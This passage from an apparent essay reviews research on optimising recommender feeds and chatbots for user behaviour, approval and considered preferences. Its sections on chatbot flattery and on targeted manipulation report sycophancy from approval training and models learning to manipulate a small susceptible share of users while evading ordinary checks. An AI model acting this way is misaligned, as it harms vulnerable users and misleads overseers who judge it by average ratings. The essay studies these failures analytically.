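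| Any higher | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a site tried to lengthen visits by making its items more moreish, visits would get steadily longer until users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit.

The site can't detect the problem from visit length. Suppose the average visit grows from five items to six. If it grows because the items hold the reflective side's interest for longer (*q* rises to 0.833), the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6. If it grows because moreishness rises to 0.5, the benefit falls from 5 to 4.

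Moreishness isn't always bad, because a gripping video may also be a better one. If *v* were 2 + *p* in the example above, the benefit would rise to about 6.5 when *p* is 0.55, and fall to zero only when visits reached 14.5 items. Long visits can also mislead a site when nobody is acting on impulse. In a summary of the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, Raghavan gives the example of somebody looking for a tutorial, who would leave satisfied after one clear video but keep watching through a series of confusing ones.

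The model probably overstates people's ability to leave. Its reflective side resembles Beth, who knows she would give in to doughnuts and plans her route accordingly. A user more like Alice might think that *p* is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. She would expect to watch 6 items for a benefit of 4, but would watch 14 for a benefit of −4. She would quit only if she learned from her regrets, and the students who overestimated their own generosity suggest that people are slow to apply such lessons to themselves.

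### Posts and friends on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether systems pick up more prejudice from hasty behaviour than from careful behaviour. They made the comparison on Facebook, where people scroll through posts quickly but think a little more before adding a friend. In a survey of 300 users, people reported more deliberation about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures.

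The researchers then held video calls with 662 American users, who shared their screens. An interviewer noted the order of the first 60 posts in each user's feed and the apparent race of the people who posted them. Users rated how much they wanted to see each person's post, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In a similar check of friend suggestions with 436 of the users, the researchers detected no difference and could rule out a gap of more than about 0.19 places.

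They found the same pattern with 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups. The feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable gap, but with such a small sample they could have missed a gap of up to 0.84 places.

In the American feeds, the difference of one place in 60 was enough to rank posts from the least wanted quarter by people of the user's own race above posts from the next quarter up by people of other races. The feed evidently didn't follow users' stated wishes very closely.

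The researchers didn't tell users that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked guessed its purpose, which makes it less likely that users hid their prejudices when rating the posts. A more serious weakness is that the feed and the friend suggestions differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them. The researchers also asked a different question about suggested friends, how familiar the person was, so the two checks didn't hold quite the same thing constant.

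To isolate the effect of haste, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose names signalled their race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, while the others were 1.4 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked such films 2.7 places higher, and one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

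A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less support to the theory. The participants' favouritism was too small to distinguish from chance, and was slightly smaller when they were rushed (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet algorithms trained on their choices moved films up by 3.3 places when participants were rushed and 1.9 when they were not. Agan and colleagues see this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal and enlarge a bias too faint to detect in the choices. The algorithms could also have enlarged some chance patterns.

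The bias can grow again when people respond to the ranking. For 104 of the American users, the researchers recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. If Facebook trained its next ranking on reactions, it would be learning from the group of posts with the highest own-race share.

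### Anger on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the Twitter feeds of 806 American users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted behaviour such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the tweets from both versions, mixed together in random order.

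The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents and slightly better about their own side. Readers also felt angrier, but a little happier too.

Overall, users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the latest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a designer who relied on usage would have concluded that it was serving them well. That conclusion conflicted with what users said they wanted mainly on political tweets.

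Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and keeping the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The new feed also did no better than Twitter's at improving how users felt about their opponents.

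This complicates the lesson from Facebook, because it shows that designers can't assume reflection removes prejudice. Facebook users wanted posts by people of other races about as much as posts by people of their own race, so following their ratings would have reduced the bias. But Twitter users deliberately favoured their political side, and following their ratings might shelter them further from opposing views.

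The simulated feed had very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if more had been available. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more of their own side. That worked because the researchers had added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

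### Chatbots that aim to please

Chatbot companies can ask users to rate each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings seem to reflect what people want better than time spent on a site does. But people like being told they are right, so a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the updated model endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT praised the "clean burn of hunger". OpenAI went back to an earlier version within days.

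In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early view was that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

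OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it. Such trials measure approval, usage, and which of two answers people prefer when they see both, so they are unlikely to detect a fault that comes from training on approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed off, but OpenAI released the update because the trials had gone well.

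Experiments have since confirmed that people like flattering answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less flattering model's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. This happened whether they considered hypothetical conversations or chatted with the model themselves. None of the personal traits the researchers measured significantly changed the effect.

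The harm often occurs outside the conversation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes earlier research in which flattering AI made people more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships. In another experiment, people working on a technical task found it harder to correct their misconceptions when the AI flattered them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a model that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with one that argued back. It reports that, over time, flattery made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Someone who gives a pleasant chat a thumbs-up can't yet know how it will affect their later conversations with friends.

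However, flattery doesn't always win people over. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* notes that flattery's effect on trust depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement. A model that praises everything may annoy users, which would help its designers notice the problem. They would find it harder to notice milder flattery that users enjoy.

### Targeting the few

An average approval score can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

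An example with invented numbers shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest answer earns an average approval of 0.70 from every user, while a manipulative one earns 0.90 from the susceptible 2% and 0.30 from the rest. Being honest with everyone scores 0.70, and manipulating everyone scores about 0.31. Manipulating only the susceptible users and being honest with the rest scores 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90, or 0.704. Training rewards even this slight improvement over honesty if the model can tell which users are susceptible.

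Ordinary checks could easily miss the problem. A tester who read 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of encountering no susceptible users. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they backfired and sometimes made the manipulation subtler. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what approval training can produce, but not how often companies' chatbots manipulate real people.

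### Whose preferences count when they change

A system can also succeed more by changing what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this out of their model, in which a user's tastes stay the same however much they watch. But in *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite evidence from some narrower settings that recommendations change people's preferences and reduce the variety of what they see and buy.

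Suppose the kitchen's owner now values salad at 1 more than crisps. If she ate crisps for 20 evenings, her taste would change, and from then on she would value crisps at 2 more than salad. The assistant is planning her next 100 evenings and counts whichever food she likes less as worth 0.

| Whose preferences count | Salad every evening | Crisps every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Hers today | 100 | 0 |
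| Hers at the time of each meal | 100 | 160 |
| Hers after the change | 0 | 200 |

An assistant that tried to maximise her satisfaction at each meal would feed her crisps until she liked them. She might then be sincerely grateful, and a survey would record a success. She would object if asked today, but the survey would capture her views only after they had changed. Comparing her satisfaction before and after the change also assumes that both can go on one scale, which is hard to justify.

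Always giving priority to today's preferences would prevent this, but it would also prevent welcome changes. For example, an assistant that always followed a child's current tastes in food might keep the child from learning to like anything else. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. Every one either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious.

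Carroll and colleagues also examined how far ahead a system should plan. An assistant that considered only tonight's dinner would serve salad, because salad is worth more to her tonight, and would never start to change her taste. They conclude that limiting how far ahead a system plans can help, but only partly.

This complicates one remedy for flattery. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback. That should penalise a chatbot whose praise soon becomes tiresome. But the longer the period over which a system is optimised, the more it can raise its score by changing what satisfies its users.

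### Reactions to being predicted

People may also behave differently because they believe a system can predict them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction.

Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1, while Box B contained either $3 or nothing. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that they would take Box B alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But anyone who felt that the AI had correctly predicted their choice might take only Box B, hoping that this meant it contained $3.

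In the first study, 41% of participants took only Box B, giving up a sure dollar, when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15.3% with a random process. Across both studies, believing that an AI had predicted their choice multiplied the odds that participants would give up the dollar by 3.39, although no AI was actually making predictions.

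Naito and Shirado say that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. That probably overstates its influence, since a fair number of people also gave up the dollar when a random process filled the box. Compared with the random process, the AI raised the share who gave it up by 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second. Human predictors had a slightly larger effect. In a third study with imagined situations, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 26.7% of cases when an AI had predicted their behaviour, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

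The researchers note that leaving the dollar can be rational for somebody who treats their own choice as evidence of the prediction. By this reasoning, if the predictor's accuracy is *a*, Box B alone is worth 3*a* on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *a*), so Box B alone is better only if *a* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar had no more faith in the AI than those who took the dollar. Some may have been confident enough to justify leaving it, but many were probably acting on a vaguer feeling that the AI knew what they would do.

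In a fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share taking only Box B fell steadily, so the unchanged prediction became more accurate. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that Box B was empty every time, and people who took only that box learned they were getting nothing. Even so, 30.6% took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random condition.

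A kitchen assistant that announced "you'll want crisps tonight" might influence its owner in a similar way. If she then ate crisps, the assistant would record a correct prediction, but she wouldn't know what she would have eaten without the announcement, and the assistant's data wouldn't show it.

### Can platforms correct course?

Companies can notice a problem before users leave. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining usage data with surveys, return rates, and tests of features such as autoplay. If people watch much less of some kind of video once autoplay is off, that kind is probably moreish. Return visits are also useful because, in the model, the reflective side decides whether to come back. They would be weaker evidence for someone like Alice.

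Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users and posts to learn which kinds of content people click on more, or less, than their ratings would suggest, then adjusting the ranking of all similar content. The site wouldn't need to decide in advance which groups might suffer from prejudice. The method is promising, but the paper only proposes it, and it would reproduce any prejudice people express in their ratings. Morewedge and colleagues warn against replacing behaviour with stated preferences altogether, because people often can't explain what they like.

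Some evidence suggests that changing feeds can help. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that a ranking, designed to play down extreme users and better represent the overall conversation, reduced divisive content and increased people's enjoyment. Another experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), found that moving hostile political posts up or down changed how people felt about their opponents. The paper also describes mixed results from earlier attempts. Showing people more from the other side reduced polarisation in one experiment and increased it in another, and chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on political attitudes during the 2020 American election.

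Giving users more control is another option, and OpenAI promised this too after withdrawing its update. Twitter already let people switch to a chronological feed when Milli and colleagues ran their audit. But a control works only if people know when to use it. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users reported greater well-being, and used Facebook 22% less once the payments ended. They could have cut down at any time, but apparently needed a paid break to do so.

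Asking users works less well if the system influences their answers. A survey could reveal that Twitter users didn't want the political tweets they were getting, because they could judge the tweets fairly independently of the ranking. But asking people to rate a flattering chatbot may only measure how well the flattery worked. OpenAI still released a flattering model after trials that included direct comparisons between answers. Better evidence might come from outside the conversation, such as whether the chatbot's advice turned out well or whether users later made up with a friend they had complained about.

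Even a successful correction may look like a failure in a company's usual measurements. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds on X contained less hostile content spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes. In the numerical example above, a site that reduced moreishness from 0.8 to 0.5 would quadruple its users' benefit but lose a third of their viewing.

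## Using people's considered judgement as the target

Clicks, ratings and survey answers record what people do or say at one moment, even if they are rushed, tired or flattered. An assistant could instead aim for what a person would choose after understanding the options and thinking carefully. It would only need to know what the kitchen's owner would choose after such thought. She wouldn't have to explain her evenings or say which of her habits are mistakes.

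### Three assumptions about error

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose this as the goal for AI systems that help people make decisions. They write *D*(*X*) for the choice a person actually makes in circumstances *X*. They write *D*\*(*X*) for the choice she would make if she had all the information she could feasibly get at the time, understood it and thought it through. The difference is her error:

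ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

The philosopher John Rawls used the terms "considered judgment" and "reflective equilibrium" in 1971 to describe moral beliefs that survive careful thought, and Ludwig and colleagues extend the terms to everyday decisions. A considered choice can still turn out badly, because new events can spoil a sensible plan. The person also doesn't have to do all the thinking herself, as long as she ends up with the choice that careful thought would have produced.

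Ludwig and colleagues use the formula to compare three familiar approaches:

- Economists who rely on revealed preferences assume that the error is zero, or small enough to ignore.
- Policymakers who "nudge" people, by changing how options are presented, assume that everyone errs in the same direction, or at least that most people do.
- Designers of recommender systems usually assume that errors average out to zero once the system knows enough about the person and the situation.

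In the kitchen, the first approach would let the owner buy what she likes. A nudger might put the crisps on the top shelf, assuming that people eat too many. A recommender system would offer her crisps in the evening and salad when she orders ahead, treating both choices as right on average. None of these approaches allows for large errors that differ from person to person.

Employers can raise retirement savings by enrolling workers automatically, and in one survey more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. But whether a particular worker benefits depends on where the money comes from. She might buy fewer clothes, run up credit card debt or stop visiting her ageing parents.

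In an invented company of 100 workers, 80 save $100 a month too little and 20, who have expensive debts to repay, save $50 too much. If automatic enrolment raised everyone's savings by $100 a month, the average error would fall from $90 to $30. The company could reasonably call this a success, but the 20 workers in debt would now be saving $150 too much.

Ludwig and colleagues prefer the model of Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which workers could discuss their savings with an adviser. Of the 315 workers approached, 286 wanted advice. Among those who met the adviser, 28% raised their contributions at once, 56% arranged for increases to start at their next pay rise, and 16% chose no increase. An AI could offer such conversations cheaply to far more people. It could explain the options, forecast risks such as losing a job, and point out common reasoning errors, but leave the decision to the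 person.

This approach still requires some self-knowledge. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a mother choosing a school, who may not fully understand what she wants, may struggle to put it into words, or may be wrong about it. A good conversation could help with all three problems, but she would have to recognise the right answer when she reached it. If the AI instead tried to infer her considered choice from her behaviour, it would again need an error model. Ludwig and colleagues say existing theories are too vague to provide one. Psychologists know, for example, that a run of negative cases can distort a doctor's next diagnosis, but an error model would have to specify by how much.

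### Would she change her mind?

A designer who wants to aim at considered choices needs a way to recognise them. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a choice is stable by giving a small random sample of users more information, other suggestions or a different description of the options. People who have reached reflective equilibrium should change their choices less often, because they have already taken such things into account. Ludwig and colleagues describe the test as imperfect and would trust it only in some circumstances.

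The test makes most sense when people have misunderstood something. In New York City, 47% of people summoned to court for low-level offences failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, the figure fell by 7 percentage points, so at least some of those who missed court evidently hadn't made a considered decision to skip it. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* proposes a related measure of how much people lose by misunderstanding the consequences of their choices. The paper says this measure works even when other biases also affect those choices. The test makes less sense for the kitchen's owner, who hasn't misunderstood anything about crisps.

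Her choices could shift for reasons unrelated to how well she has considered them. On the scale used earlier for her two habits, she leans towards crisps by 1.386 in the evening and towards salad by 1.0 when ordering ahead. Suppose rewording the options pushes her 0.5 away from whichever she favours. Her chance of choosing crisps in the evening would fall from 80% to 71%, and her chance of choosing salad in advance would fall from 73% to 62%. The evening choice is slightly more stable, so the test would favour crisps, but only because she leaned further towards them to begin with.

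The result also doesn't distinguish Account A, where guilt makes her order salad, from Account B, where temptation makes her eat crisps, because both predict the same shifts. A message that weakened only temptation, or only guilt, might distinguish them, but the designer would need to know beforehand which one it weakened.

Stubborn people would also pass the test. A user who overlooks every failure of her favourite option will stick with it whatever she hears, while a thoughtful person choosing between two good options might switch at the slightest suggestion. The result also depends on which suggestions the tester chooses. If the suggestions include every persuasive trick an advertiser can think of, hardly anyone will pass.

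Many designers would skip the test and treat the owner's week-ahead order as her considered choice. This selects Account B, but only because somebody has decided that advance choices count. Advance choices also depend on when people make them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. If the kitchen's owner always places her order after lunch, she may be choosing some of the salad because she is full.

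### Which choices to discard

Economists have long argued about whose judgement should prevail when a person's choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for settling as much as possible without guessing what anyone secretly wants. Option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If her choices between them conflict, the rule leaves them unranked.

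The rule depends on which choices involve the same options. To test this, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else decides for the owner. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. The time at which she chooses disappears if someone else decides, which makes it a feature of her choosing. Similarly, if she will be tired on Thursday evening, that is part of what Thursday's dinner will be like, whoever does the shopping, but whether she picks the dinner a week earlier or at the cupboard is not. Her order and her evening choice therefore concern the same dinner, and they conflict.

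Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation was far away. Others would trust the later one because people only properly appreciate a reward when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle this. Asking the owner which of her choices should count doesn't help, because she has to answer at some particular time. If she answers a week ahead, she is judging from a distance, and the two sides disagree about whether distance improves her judgement. Asking her when she would like to be asked has the same problem, because she has to answer that question at some particular time too.

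They do allow a designer to discard some choices. If someone misunderstood what was on offer, her choice is a poor guide to what is good for her. In one of their examples, a person picks *x* when both options are described aloud, but *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for her to read the written part, the first choice is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice that is made under such a misunderstanding and conflicts with choices made without one. By this definition, Americans who look the wrong way and step into British traffic have made a mistake, because they didn't see that stepping out meant being hit by a car.

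This definition requires little self-knowledge. People needn't explain their motives, because a simple test can show whether they knew the relevant facts, and they can say if they overlooked something. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used evidence from neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters familiar cues. They would therefore discard choices made near those cues and keep those made elsewhere. A designer who wanted to discard choices made in sight of a packet of crisps would need similar evidence that seeing the packet distorts the owner's forecast of how much she will enjoy them.

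Without such evidence, the rule gives the assistant very little guidance. If the owner never eats tinned sardines when crisps or salad are available, the assistant can rule out sardines but can't choose between the other two. If she ate salad on just one evening in a hundred and crisps on the rest, the rule, taken literally, would leave the two unranked unless the designer could show that she had been confused that evening.

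Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only decisions in which a person fixes a whole plan at once. They prove that, for someone who gives extra weight to the present when deciding how to spend money over time, the best plan is then the one she would have chosen at the beginning. This supports advance choices less than it seems to, because the result arises partly from the fact that people cannot choose what they spent in the past, so their later choices don't show how they would then rank the original plan. A similar rule for food orders would let a New Year's resolution override every weekly order that followed.

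### Is there a rational self to recover?

Infante and colleagues object to preference purification, their name for the wider project of working out what people would prefer if they reasoned without error. They regard Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar. They argue that purification assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, whose decisions are distorted by a psychological shell. But nobody, they say, has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why its preferences should be any more consistent than ours.

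In one experiment, students who had to choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given the mug and had to decide whether to sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is hardly a good reason to double its value, so something has gone wrong, as it has when people price one bet higher than another but would rather play the lower-priced one. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Removing the bias requires a correct price, and there may not be one.

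Infante and colleagues develop the point with Joe, an ordinary man who chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, knowledge and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still find that nothing he knows makes one better overall. If so, he could follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without any error of reasoning, and his choices would depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do.

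Infante and colleagues still accept that people who pay more than they need to for exactly the same electricity have probably made a mistake, because everyone can agree that the cheaper tariff is better. They doubt only that a similar ranking exists for mugs, or for apples and Mars bars.

Their critics reply that nobody needs to believe in an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2025), writes that he recognises himself in behavioural economists' descriptions of human failings when he remembers overeating or judging a student's essay too harshly. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how a mind produces them. On this view, an observer can say that two of Joe's preferences conflict without imagining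 a better reasoner inside him.

These replies defend the idea of correcting a person by her own standards, but those corrections may not lead to one answer. There are usually several ways to make inconsistent preferences consistent. The kitchen's owner could do so by giving up crisps or ordering fewer salads.

The statistician Leonard Savage provided a real case of somebody resolving such a conflict by reflection. In the early 1950s he considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violated his own theory of rational choice. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

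| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so he decided to ignore them. For the other 11 tickets, Gambles 1 and 3 are identical, as are Gambles 2 and 4. Since he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, he concluded that he should reverse his second choice and prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. But he could also have become consistent by reversing his first choice, and somebody less attached to his theory might have kept both original preferences. Savage's considered judgement depended on which of his beliefs he was most reluctant to give up.

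### When neither option is better

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a more general reason why careful thought might not produce a ranking. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains her argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, in which only taste matters. You try both and find them delicious in such different ways that neither tastes better. If they tasted equally good, adding a little whipped cream to the pie, which you think improves it, should make the pie better than the sorbet, but it often doesn't. So neither is better, and they aren't equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par".

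A person may have no preference between pie and sorbet, and still have none when cream is added to the pie, even though they prefer pie with cream to plain pie. Most AI systems that serve preferences give each option a number, and no set of numbers can represent this pattern. If the pie and the sorbet both score 5, the pie with cream must score more than 5, and therefore higher than the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet have different scores, one already ranks above the other before the cream is added.

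A sceptic could say that you are just unsure which dessert you prefer, and that the cream is too small an improvement to settle it. Chang replies that you have tasted both and have authority over how things taste to you. That reply is fairly convincing for desserts, though people can be surprisingly unaware of what influenced a choice they have just made. It is less convincing for careers, because nobody can try two whole careers before choosing one.

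Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of choosing between life in a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and life in a secure country with no political freedom. They cite experimental evidence that people do have such gaps in their preferences. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health and pleasure, weighs these against each other if she can, and then acts. On this model, the kitchen's owner may judge the health and the taste of crisps the same way every time but weigh them differently in the evening. The owner would then have to find the right weights by reflecting, and there may not be any.

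If two options are on a par for the owner, her considered choice *D*\*(*X*) has no single value, and neither does her error. The stability test would also mislead the designer, because wavering between such options looks the same as not having thought enough. To help, the owner would have to distinguish "I don't know yet" from "neither is better", which is hard to tell about oneself.

Chang thinks that people can still choose rationally in such cases by committing to an option, which gives them a reason to favour it. The owner might decide to be someone who eats salad. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not make such choices for people. This seems right for emigration but too strict for dinner, where the assistant has to buy something and neither purchase would be a mistake. But the assistant can't treat such options as interchangeable. If it swapped pie with cream for sorbet, and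 later swapped the sorbet for plain pie, each swap would look harmless, but the owner would end up with something worse than she started with. To avoid this, the assistant has to keep track of what it has already given up on her behalf.

### Defining the target by a procedure

Some AI researchers have proposed that designers specify a process of reflection and use its result as the target. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed this for humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted an AI to act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in box B, handing him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants.

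That case requires correcting only one belief. Yudkowsky recognised that longer extrapolations could go wrong, and described several warning signs. Small differences in the process might lead to very different conclusions, which he called spread. A person's extrapolated wishes might contradict one another, which he called muddle. They might also be too distant from her present views for her to understand. He wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

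In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano described in more detail how a system could use predictions of a person to define such a target. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal. A simplified version for the kitchen would work like this:

1. The designer collects data on the owner and builds a model that predicts what she would do or say in any situation.
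2. The designer describes an ideal setting for reflection. It might include unlimited time, a library, her own food records, experts to question and a powerful computer. In Christiano's version, she could use these resources to improve the process itself.
3. At the end, the imagined owner writes down what the assistant should aim for. In Christiano's version, this is a complete scoring rule for possible outcomes.
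4. The assistant acts on its best estimate of what she would write. It needn't simulate every step, just as an engineer can estimate a quantity without calculating it exactly.

Using the owner's considered judgement as the target requires good predictions of her behaviour but no model of her mistakes. Even a complete table of her behaviour wouldn't label the mistakes, but the procedure only has to look up what she would write after reflecting in the ideal setting. There, she would judge for herself whether her evening crisps were a lapse.

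The owner needs hardly any self-knowledge today, but her imagined self has to acquire it. This is partly plausible, since a simulated month without crisps might show her whether she missed them. But if Account A is true, long reflection could strengthen the guilt that pushes her towards salad, and she would then write "salad" with great conviction. A supporter of the procedure would have to accept that answer as right by definition, while a supporter of Account A would say that the procedure had only strengthened her bias.

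### How far to trust the procedure

The conclusion could depend on the order in which the imagined owner considers the arguments. Suppose she starts out undecided, and an argument moves her by 1 if it supports her current view or she has none, but by only 0.5 if it goes against her view. If she hears the case for pleasure and then the case for health, she moves 1 towards crisps and 0.5 back, so she ends up favouring crisps by 0.5. If she hears the same arguments in the opposite order, she ends up favouring salad by 0.5. More time might correct this if she went back over both arguments with an open mind, but it might also give her longer to defend her first impression.

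A designer could run many versions of the process with different starting moods and orders of argument, and have the assistant act only when nearly all of them agree. This would follow Yudkowsky's advice to hold back where wishes diverge. It also resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks options only when a person's choices never conflict, and like that rule it can leave the harder questions unanswered. The assistant would learn that she shouldn't eat spoiled food, which was already obvious, but might learn nothing about whether she should eat the crisps.

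The procedure also depends on predictions far outside the available data. There is some encouraging evidence that models can predict people's answers to new questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States to choose which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, based on stories that differed in matters such as income, health and age at death. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, the same pairs before the human results were public, and estimate that it picked the life most people preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs. Its choice also predicted a person's answer better than another person's choice did.

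Knowing the majority's preference is less useful for predicting one person's choice. The correlation between different people's choices was only 0.22, which means that two people agreed about 61% of the time. If every pair of stories had divided people in the same proportions, about 73% would have chosen the more popular life. Always predicting the majority's choice would then have mispredicted about one person in four. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether specific individuals' choices can be predicted. People also typically spent about two minutes on each choice, far less than years of reflection.

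Nobody has ever spent a thousand years thinking with a perfect library, so nobody could check a forecast of the result. Small errors might also build up. A model that predicted each step of the owner's thinking with 99.9% accuracy would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 10,000 steps in a row right. It wouldn't need to get every step right if most trains of thought led to the same conclusion. But where they diverge, the assistant might confidently follow the reflections of someone no longer much like her.

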